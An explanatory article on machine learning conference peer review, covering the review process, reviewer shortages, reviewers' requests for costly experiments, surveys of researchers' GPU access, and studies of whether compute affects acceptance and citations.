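# Peer review at machine learning conferences: costly experiment requests, exclusion and the policing of reviewers

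## How does a machine learning conference decide which papers to accept?

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which computers learn to do tasks from data. Its researchers publish mainly at large annual conferences. The best known are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). CVPR is equally prominent in computer vision, as are ACL and EMNLP in language technology. All of them choose papers by peer review, in which other researchers, nearly all unpaid, read each submission, score it and recommend whether to accept it. Reviewers often ask for more or larger experiments, some of which need more computing power than the authors can obtain. The harm such a request can do depends on who makes it and at what stage.

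### Why conferences and not journals

In machine learning the conference paper is the final publication, whereas in most sciences a conference talk previews a later journal article. The usual explanation is speed, since a conference decides by a fixed date, while a journal sets no date and may ask for several rounds of revision. For its 2026 meeting, NeurIPS set a full-paper deadline of 6 May and a decision date of 24 September, twenty weeks later. Even that is slow for parts of the field. Chen, Duan and colleagues (2025), who argue in *Position* for breaking up the big conferences, say the life cycle of AI research is often less than seven months.

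Machine learning has journals, and some of their authors also present their papers at conferences. NeurIPS (2026) listed 88 papers from three journals whose authors would present them in its Journal Track for added visibility. In *NeurIPS 2026*, Sokolov and Kogan (2026) count 7,896 papers in the main track. The 88 are only part of what those journals publish, but there is no movement of papers from conferences to journals on a comparable scale.

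Sculley, Snoek and Wiltschko (2019) point out in *Avoiding a Tragedy of the Commons in the Peer Review Process* that in fields that rely on journals, professional editors, usually with a doctorate in the subject, screen submissions, pick the reviewers and settle disputes. At a machine learning conference, volunteers do all of this within a few months, and by custom every paper gets the same number of reviews. In 2018, the 1,366 NeurIPS submissions that averaged an overall score of 4 or below were almost certain to be rejected, but they still took up more than 4,000 reviews.

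Acceptance matters a great deal to a researcher's career. Doctoral programmes and employers often treat a list of accepted papers as shorthand for ability, since few people outside a specialty can judge the work. CSRankings, a widely used ranking of computer science departments, counts papers at selected conferences. Chen and colleagues calculated from its data that AI faculty members now publish more than 4.5 papers a year each, about double the number a decade earlier. They also collected 405 Reddit threads about conferences and classed over 71% as negative; 35% contained words such as "anxiety" or "burnout". People with a grievance are more likely to start a thread, so the Reddit finding is much weaker than the one about publication rates.

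### One paper, from submission to decision

The *Main Track Handbook* of NeurIPS (2026) lays down the procedure in detail, and the other conferences differ from it mostly in particulars.

Authors upload a paper of at most nine pages, plus references and appendices, to OpenReview, the website NeurIPS uses for reviewing. They remove their names and anything else that identifies them, because review is double-blind, meaning that authors and reviewers do not learn each other's names. A paper that identifies its authors faces desk rejection, which means the organisers reject it for breaking the rules without judging its scientific merit. The blinding is imperfect because authors may post the same paper elsewhere under their own names, and NeurIPS can only instruct reviewers not to look for it.

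Reviewers then bid for the papers they would like to read, and the organisers use the bids to assign the papers. Nobody may review a paper by someone they have written a paper with, or shared an institution with, in the last three years. A reviewer who feels unqualified for a paper tells its area chair, the person who oversees the reviews of a set of papers and recommends a decision on each.

Each reviewer writes a summary, a discussion of strengths and weaknesses, and ideally three to five questions. The reviewer also rates the paper's quality, clarity, significance and originality from 1 to 4, their own confidence from 1 to 5, and the paper overall from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). An overall score of 3 favours rejection and a 4 favours acceptance, though the review form labels both "borderline".

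Next the area chair writes a first meta-review, an assessment that draws the reviews together. In earlier years the meta-review came only at the end, but in 2026 NeurIPS added an earlier version so that authors have it before they reply, as NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* explains. In it, the area chair tells the authors that the objections look too large to repair, lists the questions they must answer for the paper to get in, or, for a few papers, says that acceptance is likely. An area chair who lists questions should be ready to accept the paper if the authors answer them all.

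The authors reply to the reviews in a written rebuttal, usually due within days. At NeurIPS they have 10,000 characters per review. They cannot upload files or revise the paper, but they can withdraw it. At first, the reviewers and the area chair cannot see the rebuttals. Then the authors, reviewers and area chair can read and respond to one another's comments, and reviewers can change their reviews and scores. In the last phase, the reviewers and area chair finish the discussion without the authors, who can no longer see it.

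The rules both discourage and encourage new experiments at this stage. Under the NeurIPS handbook, a rebuttal may contain new results, but it should only clarify the original submission, which remains the basis for the decision. However, the handbook also lists a missing comparison as an example of what an area chair might ask authors to address, and reviewers are supposed to revise their reviews when they learn something new. Authors who can produce a new result in a few days therefore have good reason to do so.

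The area chair then revises the meta-review and recommends a decision. The area chair doesn't have to follow the reviewers' scores, but overruling unanimous reviewers calls for a justification as thorough as a full review. A senior area chair, who supervises about ten area chairs, checks that their recommendations apply consistent standards and takes the hard cases to the program chairs. The program chairs run the process and are responsible for the final decisions. At CVPR, area chairs instead decide in groups of three.

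In *NeurIPS 2025 Area Chair Experience*, the area chair leimao describes recommending four of seven papers for acceptance. One of the four had a 4 or a 5 from every reviewer, but its scores were still below the average for papers recommended that year, and leimao had to defend it to the senior area chairs. A year later, leimao handled 16 papers and recommended one, according to *ICML 2026 Area Chair Experience*. Two batches prove little about the average area chair, but they fit the official position that there is no quota for any one area chair's batch.

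After the decision, NeurIPS publishes the reviews, the meta-review and the discussion with the authors for every accepted paper, but keeps the reviewers anonymous. Authors whose papers were rejected have two weeks to choose whether to make the same material public. ICLR has long made submissions and reviews public on OpenReview while reviewing is still under way, including those for papers it later rejects, which is why people who study peer review so often use ICLR data.

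The language technology conferences separate reviewing from deciding. Authors submit a paper to ACL Rolling Review (ARR), a reviewing service shared by the field's main conferences, and receive reviews and a meta-review. They can then revise the paper for another round of review or commit it, with its reviews attached, to a conference such as ACL or EMNLP, whose chairs decide whether to accept it.

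### How many papers, and who reads them

ICML (2026) reports 24,661 main-track submissions for that year. CVPR's *Main Conference Program* (2026) gives a total of 16,092 submissions, 24% more than in 2025. ICLR received 19,797 submissions for 2026, four times the number for 2023, according to a tally in root's forum post *Record-Breaking Submissions* (2025). NeurIPS submissions grew from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, according to *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (NeurIPS, 2025).

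| Conference | Submissions | Accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2026 | 24,661 | 6,552 | 26.6% |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 21,575 | 5,290 | 24.5% |
| ICLR 2026 | 19,797 | 5,355 | 27.0% |
| CVPR 2026 | 16,092 | 4,089 | 25.4% |

The ICLR row is approximate because its acceptances come from Sokolov and Kogan, whose count for ICML is 200 below the official one. They count 7,896 accepted papers at NeurIPS 2026, about 50% more than the year before. If NeurIPS accepted the same share of submissions as in 2025, it received roughly 32,000.

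NeurIPS (2025) lists 21,921 technical reviewers and 1,985 area chairs in its fact sheet, or about one reviewer per submission. CVPR had 25,149 reviewers in 2026. With at least three reviews per paper, each CVPR reviewer wrote about two on average.

Conferences cap the number of papers each reviewer handles, to protect volunteers. Sculley and colleagues gave six as the typical limit in 2018. They pointed out that once every relevant expert has a full load, each additional paper has to go to somebody less expert, and they noted that reviewing often falls to students near the end of their doctorates. They also argued that people who read only a handful of submissions have little to compare them with and so find it hard to learn the conference's standard. Their evidence that reviews had suffered was informal. When they looked through hundreds of past reviews for good examples to put in a guide,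 they had trouble finding any that covered all the criteria thoroughly. They did not measure whether students review worse than professors.

The shortage has not eased since. Su and Su, the conference's integrity chairs, write in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews* that submissions have grown exponentially while the pool of high-quality reviewers has grown much more slowly. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues complain in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review* that part of the growth comes from authors who submit many small variations on one theme, which generative AI makes easier. CVPR now limits the number of papers per author.

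The most direct source of new reviewers is the people who submit papers. Under reciprocal reviewing, they must also review. CVPR requires this of every author whom the program chairs consider qualified. If NeurIPS authors who also serve as reviewers are late with their reviews, they and their co-authors cannot see the reviews of their own papers until the late reviews are finished, or until two days before the rebuttal period ends. These rules make the supply of reviewers grow with the number of papers, but they don't make reviewers more experienced, and a field that doubles in a few years consists largely of newcomers.

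Area chairs are supposed to make up for this. In its *Peer Review FAQ*, ICML asks for senior area chairs with reviewing experience so that they can guide reviewers and check their work. But area chairs have heavy workloads too. CVPR had 909 area chairs in 2026, with an average of almost 18 papers and more than 50 reviews each.

### What reviewers see in a results table

Most machine learning papers are experimental, and much of the argument between reviewers and authors is about a table of results. Suppose a small university group has a new method for sorting hospital letters by urgency. The group fine-tunes a language model, which means taking a model that someone else has trained and training it a little further on a set of letters much smaller than the original training data. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, step by step, until it does well on example data. Training the largest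 models from scratch can take millions of GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one graphics processor, the standard chip for machine learning, running for one hour. The group's table, with invented figures, might look like this.

| Method | Letters sorted correctly | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.2% | 40 |
| Best published method | 84.0% | 60 |
| New method | 85.1% | 50 |
| New method without its filtering step | 82.0% | 50 |

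The top two rows are baselines, existing methods that the authors compare with their own. The second is also the state of the art (SOTA), the best published result on this test, and the new method scores 1.1 percentage points higher. The bottom row is an ablation, an experiment that removes or changes one part of a method to see what it contributes. Without the filtering step, the new method loses 3.1 points of its 3.9-point gain over ordinary fine-tuning, so that step accounts for most of the improvement.

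The last column measures compute, the processing capacity used to train and test models. The whole table took 200 GPU-hours, which is about two days for a group with four GPUs.

One reviewer asks for another ablation, which takes 50 GPU-hours. The group can run it overnight and report the result in the rebuttal. Another reviewer asks whether the result holds for a model ten times as large. With the same data, the compute needed for training rises roughly in proportion to the size of the model, so repeating the table takes about 2,000 GPU-hours, or three weeks on the group's four chips, if the larger model fits in their memory. A laboratory with 400 such chips could finish the same work in an afternoon, but for this group the request is costly because it exceeds their compute budget.

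On the scale that NeurIPS gives its reviewers, "limited evaluation" is the example of a weakness for both borderline scores. A 4 means that the reasons to accept the paper outweigh the weakness, and a 3 means that they do not. How much weight a reviewer gives to a limited evaluation can therefore decide whether the paper is accepted.

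## How often do reviewers ask for experiments that authors cannot afford?

No conference publishes a count of costly requests, and a review alone doesn't show whether the authors could afford the requested experiment. The most direct evidence is still a July 2021 survey of language technology researchers, three in ten of whom said they had received at least one such request in the previous three years. Later, much larger analyses of review text show that ICLR reviewers now ask for more experiments than they did in 2020, but not what those experiments would cost.

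### The 2021 survey

Lee, Puerto and colleagues (2023) report a survey about natural language processing (NLP) research in *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research*. They emailed 19 questions to the members of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the learned society that runs the ACL conference, and posted the survey on Twitter. They received 312 responses in 17 days. Some questions were optional, so the percentages don't all refer to the same people.

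| Question | Main answers | Who answered |
|---|---|---|
| In the past three years, did reviewers request experiments too expensive for your budget? | 30.1% yes, 52.6% no | All 312 |
| If yes, was the criticism justified? | 65.9% no | Optional, number not given |
| Should reviewers justify requests for more experiments? | 83.7% yes | All 312 |
| Should authors justify how they allocate their compute budget? | 41% yes, 35.9% not sure | All 312 |
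| In the past year, did a lack of compute stop you from running an important experiment? | 57.4% yes, 36.2% no | All 312 |
| How many GPUs can you use? | 62% fewer than eight | 229 |

The 65.9% who thought the criticism unjustified are a share of those who answered a question beginning "If yes", and only 94 of the 312 participants had said yes. If nobody else answered it, at most 62 people, a fifth of the sample, thought that a reviewer had made an unjustified costly request, so Lee and colleagues' phrase "most participants" is easy to misread. The question defined a criticism as justified if the original, cheaper experiments did not sufficiently support the paper's main claims, and few authors are neutral about that when the paper is their own. Even so, about a third of those who answered did not call the criticism unjustified.

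The 83.7% is a share of the whole sample, including the many people who had never received a costly request. However, the question put respondents in the position of an author, and the extra work it proposed was for reviewers. Support fell to 41% for a proposal that authors should justify their own budgets. Respondents widely wanted explanations from reviewers but were less willing to give them as authors.

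The survey counted people rather than reviews, but its answers allow a rough estimate of how many reviews contained costly requests. Of the 94 respondents who had received such a request, 77 had received more than one, so there were at least 171 requests in three years, or a little over one for every two respondents. If we assume that the average respondent submitted two papers a year and got three reviews for each, that is 18 reviews in three years, and at least 3% of them contained a costly request. With half as many reviews, the minimum would be 6%. The same people often received more than one request, presumably because they publish a lot or work with models that are expensive to train.

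More respondents lacked compute for their own plans than had trouble with reviewers. In a single year, 57.4% could not run an experiment that was important to one of their projects.

Of the 229 people who said how many GPUs they had access to, 15 had more than 100 each, and those 15 accounted for 85.6% of the roughly 11,200 GPUs in the survey. At the other end, 87.8% of respondents shared 9.7% of the total. The survey gives only weak evidence that this is a divide between companies and universities. Researchers at large companies reported the most GPUs and students the fewest, but although a test across all five job groups found a difference among them, no pair of groups differed significantly after a correction for the number of comparisons. The groups also didn't differ significantly in whether they had received a costly request. Lee and colleagues conclude that a few extreme cases account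 for most of the inequality.

That conclusion is weaker than it looks. Only about a quarter of the respondents worked in industry, at small or large companies, and one person with 3,000 GPUs can swing a group's average. A survey of this size could easily miss a real difference. On a related question, it did find that students lacked the compute to reproduce earlier results significantly more often than researchers at large companies did.

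Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their sample does not represent the field. People chose whether to answer, and those with a grievance had more reason to. No one from Africa answered, and only 13.8% of answers came from Asia and Australia, so the survey provides little evidence about the places where compute may be scarcest. More than half of the respondents had been active in the field for five years or less, and some had probably submitted few papers in the three years the question covered. These problems bias the 30.1% figure in different directions. The survey also predates ChatGPT, and the models reviewers now regard as ordinary are much larger than those of 2021.

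### What newer evidence shows about requests

*ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025) surveyed researchers about pressure to run experiments, but not about the cost of those experiments. About 33% of respondents agreed that open reviewing compels them to do additional, unnecessary analyses or experiments during the discussion phase, and about 29% disagreed. Career stage made no clear difference. In written comments, 36 respondents said that ICLR's discussion phase brought extra stress or work, which they mostly blamed on the unlimited rounds of replies rather than on the replies being public.

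Authors' complaints are another source of evidence. ACL (2023), a report on peer review at that year's conference, found that authors complained most often of "lazy thinking", the field's term for dismissing a paper by a rule of thumb such as "too simple" or "not SOTA". Reviews with low scores and long lists of reasons to reject drew the most complaints, so the complaints partly reflect disappointment.

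Purkayastha, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LazyReview A Dataset for Uncovering Lazy Thinking in NLP Peer Reviews*, used the language model GPT-4 to pick out passages that might show lazy thinking from 684 reviews that ACL Rolling Review had collected in 2022. Experts then sorted 500 of these passages into classes. The most frequent class of lazy thinking was "extra experiments", in which the reviewer asks for more experiments without a proper justification. This does not show how many reviews contain such a request, because GPT-4 had already selected the passages as suspicious. The sorting was also difficult. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means complete agreement, two annotators scored 0.31 with the official guidelines and 0.52 with improved ones. Because they read the reviews without the papers, they could judge whether the reviewer had given a reason but not whether the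 paper needed the experiment.

The wording of a request reveals little about its cost, as one review printed by Purkayastha and colleagues shows. The paper under review tested 28 existing language models. The reviewer remarked that it had explored few ways of adapting some of the models to the task through prompts, which Purkayastha and colleagues give as an example of the extra-experiments class. Trying more prompts is cheap. But the same reviewer also expected at least three runs per model with different random seeds, the arbitrary numbers that determine a model's starting state, because models vary from one initialisation to another. For ready-made models, new seeds would mean training each model from scratch, unless its makers had published several versions.

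*Twice-Told Critiques* (Gusev, 2026) is the largest and newest analysis of what reviewers ask for. It covers almost 300,000 reviews from ICLR 2020 to ICLR 2027, the last of which became public in November 2026. An AI model, GPT-6 Luna, split each review into separate criticisms and categorized each one.

| Category | Share of criticisms, 2020–2022 | Share of criticisms, 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope of the experiments | 13% | 18% |
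| Statistical rigour | 2% | 7% |
| Clarity | 24% | 10% |
| Typos | 6% | 1% |

Much of the increase in the share of criticisms about experimental scope comes from a decline in complaints about clarity and typos. Excluding those complaints, the share about scope rises only from about 19% to 20%, while the share about statistical rigour still more than doubles, from 3% to 8%. Authors do have more of these requests to answer, however, because the total number of criticisms per review has stayed about the same, at a little over seven. An average ICLR review now contains about 1.3 criticisms of the scope of the experiments, up from about 1.0, and roughly one review in two contains a criticism of statistical rigour, up from one in seven.

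Some of this change may come from how ICLR collects reviews. The 2027 form asks for "critical weaknesses", which probably discourages remarks about typos. The 2027 reviews date from the discussion phase, while those from the early years are final versions. Gusev used human labels to check that the AI model found the criticisms, but did not check that it categorized them correctly.

The categories also don't measure how much GPU time a request takes. In the example of the hospital letters, one more ablation takes 50 GPU-hours. A second set of letters of the same size takes 200, since the group must run every method on it. Two more random seeds for every row take 400. A complaint about statistical rigour can therefore require the most GPU time, or none if the reviewer only wants a significance test on existing results.

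Reviewers' use of AI may be changing the mix of requests. *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared human reviews of ICLR papers with GPT-4's feedback on the same papers. Two researchers sorted the comments on a random sample of 500 papers by topic. Human reviewers asked for more ablations 6.71 times as often as GPT-4 did, while GPT-4 asked for experiments on more datasets 2.19 times as often as the humans. These ratios don't measure how many reviews contained either request. GPT-4 was also instructed to suggest improvements, which may have encouraged it to propose experiments.

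If current models have the same habit, reviewers who rely on them will tend to ask for expensive experiments in place of cheaper ones. One detector that Gusev used flagged 62.7% of the ICLR 2027 reviews as containing text written or edited by AI, but a second detector flagged only 16.8%. Gusev does not report whether the flagged reviews ask for more datasets, and GPT-4 is several generations old, so the link between AI use and more expensive requests is only a plausible guess.

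### What a university group can run

For *$100K or 100 Days*, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) asked academic researchers in April 2024 how much compute they could use for one project. Fifty people from 35 institutions answered, about 60% of them doctoral students. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. Better-equipped respondents could use four for weeks, or 8 to 16 for days. Most used their GPUs to fine-tune or run existing models, or to train small ones. Only 17% did pre-training, which means training a model from scratch on a large general dataset, and their models had fewer than a billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts).

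Most respondents could not easily rent more chips for a week, because 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Those who depend on a shared university cluster also have to wait their turn. One respondent reported waits of two to three days for GPUs, and another said that waits were much longer around deadlines. A three-day wait takes up almost half of a one-week rebuttal period.

A survey of fifty people who heard about it through social media and word of mouth is weak evidence, but a larger study found much the same. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 229 first authors of papers on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others adapt to particular tasks. Most projects used between one and eight GPUs, and in each year about half or more used four or fewer. Among accepted papers from 2022 to 2024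 that gave a number, the median was four GPUs, but a few projects used so many that the mean was 46. These figures count the GPUs people used, which may be fewer than they could have used, and leave out projects that nobody started for lack of GPUs.

Academic hardware can do more than many researchers assume. Khandelwal and colleagues timed short stretches of training for several well-known models, trying almost 3,000 combinations of model, hardware and settings, and calculated how long full training would take. Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, originally took three days to train on 64 GPUs. With well-chosen settings, four A100s, which are common data-centre GPUs, could train it in 18 days, using little more than a third of the original GPU time. With default settings, the same four GPUs would need 41 days. A reviewer who knows the 18-day figure may think it reasonable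 to ask for a model of this size to be trained, and over a project of several months it might be, but 18 days is far too long for a rebuttal.

### What a larger model costs

A common request is to repeat the experiments on a larger model. Its cost can be estimated from a rule of thumb:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the words and pieces of words that make up a language model's text. For each token, the model does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter.

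Suppose a group has compared four methods, with three random seeds each, by pre-training models with 1.3 billion parameters on 26 billion tokens each, and a reviewer wants the same comparison at 7 billion parameters. That takes twelve new runs, each on 140 billion tokens if the ratio stays at 20 tokens per parameter. Assume each chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations per second, a realistic speed for an H100, the faster successor to the A100.

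One run of the smaller model takes about 2 × 10^20 operations (6 × 1.3 billion × 26 billion). Dividing that by the chip's speed gives 507,000 seconds, or 141 GPU-hours.

| | 1.3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 26 billion | 140 billion |
| Operations per run | 2.0 × 10^20 | 5.9 × 10^21 |
| GPU-hours per run | 141 | 4,080 |
| GPU-hours for twelve runs | 1,690 | 49,000 |
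| Days for twelve runs on eight chips | 9 | 255 |

The larger model has 5.4 times as many parameters but costs 29 times as much, because the number of tokens grows with the number of parameters.

Eight chips running nonstop through a seven-day rebuttal provide 1,344 GPU-hours, a third of what one run of the larger model needs. To finish all twelve runs in the week, the group would need 292 chips, or eight chips 36 times as fast. Newer chips are faster than an H100, but nowhere near 36 times as fast. Even with the smaller model from the original experiments, the group could complete only nine of the twelve runs in a week. The 255 days are also about twice the median project length of 123 days in the survey by Hao and colleagues.

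The rule of thumb can be checked against measurements by Khandelwal and colleagues. They estimated that Pythia-6.9B, a model of almost the same size trained on about 300 billion tokens, would take 32 days to train on eight H100s and 77 days on eight A100s with the best settings. Scaled to 7 billion parameters and 140 billion tokens, twelve runs would take about 180 days on the H100s and about 440 on the A100s. The calculated 255 days lie between the two, so the estimate is about right for a group with good hardware and too optimistic for one with A100s. Khandelwal and colleagues also price a five-year cloud reservation of eight A100s at about $650,000, or $1.86 per GPU-hour. At that rate, the twelve runs would cost roughly $156,000 on the A100s.

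A group that only fine-tunes an existing model needs far less compute. By the same formula, fine-tuning the same 7-billion-parameter model on 20 million tokens takes about 35 minutes on one chip, and all twelve runs take about seven hours. Real runs are slower, and the model has to fit into the chip's memory, but almost any group with a data-centre GPU could still run the experiments. A request to test a larger model can therefore take an afternoon or most of a year, depending on whether the authors must train the model from scratch.

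Authors can also be unable to run an inexpensive experiment because reviewers ask for it too late. Chen and colleagues, who argue for a reviewer credit system, describe a case from a major conference in which the reviewers were split. The two who opposed the paper had acknowledged the rebuttal without giving a substantive answer. When a participant in the discussion asked what still troubled them, one wanted a test of what amounted to a combination of two existing methods, and the other wanted a closer study of the authors' own method. Chen and colleagues thought both suggestions had merit, but the rebuttal deadline had passed, so the authors could not have submitted the results however much compute they had.

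Reviewers who want to avoid costly requests can seldom find out what the authors can afford. Hao and colleagues found that only about one in six papers on foundation models states how many GPUs the authors used. Even that number is a poor guide to compute unless the paper also reports how long the GPUs ran. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) manually checked 240 language technology papers that named their GPUs and found some indication of the compute consumed in only 92. Hao and colleagues also compared 140 papers with their first authors' own accounts, and found that 46.4% of the authors had used more GPUs than the paper reported and 15% had used fewer. Some explained that they had left experiments out of the final paper, and others that they had reported only the set-up on which they ran most of their experiments.

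## Do papers that use more compute fare better in review?

They may, but there is little evidence that reviewers favour them. Hao and colleagues found that accepted and rejected ICLR submissions on foundation models used very similar amounts of compute. CVPR asked all its 2026 authors about their hardware, and one attendee's impression was that acceptance correlated strongly with the number of GPUs. Such a correlation could have several causes, including a preference for scale among reviewers.

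The worry that compute decides who takes part in research predates both comparisons. For its history, *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* cites Ahmed and Wahed's *The De-democratization of AI* (2020), on the gap between companies and universities, and Besiroglu and colleagues' *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024), on the advantages of elite institutions. A divide between institutions can exist even if reviewing is fair, because a group that abandons a project for lack of chips never submits the paper. Acceptance rates don't reflect that loss.

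### Accepted and rejected papers at ICLR

Hao and colleagues used keywords to pick out 5,889 papers on foundation models from the 34,828 papers that eight conferences accepted between 2022 and 2024. They also needed rejected papers for comparison, and only one of the eight conferences, ICLR, published them. They report 613 rejected or withdrawn ICLR papers, although the arithmetic in their appendix implies 628.

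On average, the rejected papers used fewer GPUs and less computing power than the accepted ones, and had fewer authors, but the two distributions were very similar. The averages can still differ because a few very large projects dominate them. The accepted papers used a mean of 46 GPUs, more than ten times the median, with a standard deviation of 933. If one in six of these papers stated a number, the standard error of that mean is about 30 GPUs. Adding or removing one very large project could therefore create or erase a difference in means, so the similar distributions are better evidence about the typical paper.

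They are still weak evidence. If rejected papers stated their GPU numbers as rarely as the rest, the comparison includes only about 100 of them, too few to rule out a moderate difference. The AI model that extracted the numbers, GPT-4o mini, also missed many. Two researchers checked the 312 papers in the survey of first authors and found a GPU number in 172, while the model found one in only 116. Nearly all the rejected papers date from 2024, because the keywords matched none of ICLR's rejected papers from 2022 and only 0.4% of those from 2023.

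The choice of rejected papers may also have exaggerated the difference. Hao and colleagues collected 751, then removed 123 (about one in six) that later appeared among the accepted papers of another conference, to avoid counting a paper twice. If those papers had used about as much compute as other accepted papers, keeping them would have made the two groups even more alike.

Elsewhere in the paper, Hao and colleagues claim more than this comparison supports. Their introduction associates greater access to GPUs with higher acceptance rates at eight conferences, but seven of those supplied no rejected papers, so their acceptance rates cannot be calculated. The conclusion says that the advantage of more GPU power "translates into a higher likelihood of publishing in top venues". The ICLR data show a small difference in averages, but they do not provide an estimate of that likelihood or show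 that GPU power caused the difference.

They also found that institutions with more total computing power tended to publish more papers, especially among companies, although the number of GPUs alone showed no consistent trend. But an institution can publish more papers just by submitting more. A laboratory with 25 acceptances from 100 submissions has five times as many accepted papers as one with 5 from 20, but the same acceptance rate.

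Hao and colleagues also cite Wang and colleagues (2023), who analyzed ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2022 and found that review scores were associated mainly with how novel and clear reviewers thought a paper was. Those years came before foundation models became a large part of the conference.

### Citations after acceptance

Studies limited to accepted papers can use a much larger sample. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* covers 13,921 papers from the main programmes of ACL, EMNLP and their sister conference NAACL between 2020 and 2025. Because all of them had passed review, the results concern a paper's impact after acceptance, not its chance of being accepted.

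The measure of compute is the largest hardware set-up that a paper mentions:

GPU capability = number of GPUs × peak speed of each GPU

The capability measure doesn't include how long the chips ran. Only 5,360 papers (38.5%) reported both the type and number of GPUs. Their median capability rose from 91 trillion operations per second in 2020 to 1,248 trillion in 2025, the peak speed of four A100s.

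Capability is far more concentrated than citations or awards. In each year from 2020 to 2023, the 20% of papers with the most capability held 84% to 90% of the total, but received 27% to 32% of the citations and 20% to 33% of the awards. Of these high-capability papers, 14.5% were in the most-cited 10% for their year and conference, compared with 9.1% of other papers. At those rates, more than 70% of the most-cited papers came from outside the high-capability group.

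These percentages do not account for differences in topic or team. A regression on 2,194 papers accounts for them by ranking each paper's citations against those of other papers on the same topic from the same year, and by adjusting for the conference and the numbers of authors and organisations. Ten times more capability was associated with a citation rank 3.5 percentile points higher (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 5.8), which would move a paper from the middle of its group to just above it. Adding capability to the model explained only 0.4% more of the variation in rank. With a different citation ranking, the estimate fell to 1.3 points and was compatible with zero.

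Reviewing can be unfair even if the citation gap between accepted high-compute and low-compute papers is small. If reviewers held low-compute papers to a stricter standard, only the best of them would get in, and these would be cited more than the average low-compute submission would have been, which would narrow the gap. Leniency towards high-compute papers would also narrow it, by letting in weaker ones. A study therefore needs to include rejected papers to measure how reviewers treat compute.

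The two studies disagree about whether industry papers report more computing capability than academic ones. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* found that papers with industry authors did, even after adjusting for year, conference and topic. Hao and colleagues found no significant difference, but they had only about a fifth as many papers with usable GPU numbers, so they could more easily have missed a difference.

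### CVPR's compute form

Conference organisers have the rejected papers and all the scores, which outside researchers usually lack. CVPR used this position in 2026 by requiring a Compute Reporting Form with every submission. Two of its five sections were compulsory, one on the authors' hardware and one to verify the submission, and CVPR estimated that these two would take about five minutes. In the optional sections, authors could report the compute behind the paper's main result and the total compute for the project, including failed attempts, and submit logs of the training runs. Authors who filled these in could win awards for efficiency or transparency.

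Authors had to submit the form but could decline to give the data. About three weeks before the deadline, CVPR clarified that those who could not or preferred not to report their compute should submit the form with an explanation. It listed lack of time, proprietary constraints, competition and institutional policy as possible reasons. This probably made the rule tolerable to companies but reduced the quality of the data. Companies that keep their hardware secret are likely to be among the heaviest users of compute, and their absence could weaken or strengthen the correlation, depending on how their papers did.

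CVPR promised that reviewers and area chairs would not see the compute data and that it would not affect decisions. Under the author guidelines, a separate Compute Reporting Committee would have access, but the clarification named only the program chairs, who answer for the final decisions. Reviewers can also react to a paper's compute without seeing the form, because many papers state which models the authors trained and on what hardware.

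The clarification also said that the program chairs might report how hardware correlates with review scores, review text and decisions. CVPR said that a strong relationship could support public programmes to give poorer institutions more compute, or efforts to make algorithms cheaper to run.

The claim of such a relationship comes from *CVPR 2026 Recap* (2026), a June newsletter by an attendee, who calls it the main takeaway from the survey. The newsletter gives no coefficient, so the word "strongly" is its only indication of the correlation's size.

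The size of the correlation matters because almost any correlation is statistically significant in so large a sample. With 16,092 submissions, a coefficient of 0.02 would pass the usual significance test, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. If CVPR's submissions were divided into a better-equipped half and a worse-equipped half, that coefficient would mean a gap in acceptance rates of less than two percentage points, for example 26.3% against 24.5%. A coefficient of 0.2 would mean a gap of about 17 points, which would be serious.

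Machine Heart's *ResNet and YOLO Win Time-Tested Awards at CVPR 2026* (2026) reports an average of four GPUs per researcher in the conference's data. If that is typical, much of the correlation may come from differences between groups with one GPU and groups with eight, and relatively little from the few groups with very large clusters.

The newsletter's author attributes the correlation more to the number of experiments than to larger models, because a group that tries more things is more likely to find one that works. The compulsory part of the form can't be used to test this, because it covers hardware but not running time. CVPR (2026) told authors to cover the primary experiments in the paper and to report the final model if they had done several training runs. Everything else they had tried belonged in an optional section. CVPR also promised to delete the links between forms and papers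 six months after the conference, in early December 2026. This protects authors, but afterwards nobody will be able to match the forms to citations or to later submissions of the same work.

The newsletter also cites as evidence that industry contributed to almost all the award-winning papers. Leiphone's *CVPR 开幕式* (2026), a Chinese news report on the opening ceremony, supports this. It lists five main paper awards, four of which went to teams with members at Google DeepMind, NVIDIA, Meta or Microsoft Research. The fifth, an honourable mention for best student paper, went to a team led by undergraduates at Guangdong University of Technology, who reportedly still ran their experiments on old Titan graphics cards. Their method edits images without any training, so it needs little compute. Five papers out of more than 4,000 are very weak evidence of what gets an ordinary paper accepted.

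### Low-compute topics at ACL 2023

Another way to look for a preference is to compare kinds of paper. In *Program Chairs' Report on Peer Review at ACL 2023*, Rogers, Karpinska and colleagues (2023) describe asking authors to label each submission with one or more of eleven types of contribution, including work on efficiency and low-compute settings. The chairs then looked for reviewers who had said they wanted to review the submission's types of contribution, because a reviewer who doesn't recognise a kind of contribution may mark it down or expect the wrong experiments. About 85% of the reviews they assigned this way matched on at least one type.

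Authors could also flag faults in the reviews they received. They flagged 1.2% of all reviews for not fitting the type of contribution and 5.4% for lazy thinking. Those figures cover every type of paper, so the rates for low-compute work could be higher.

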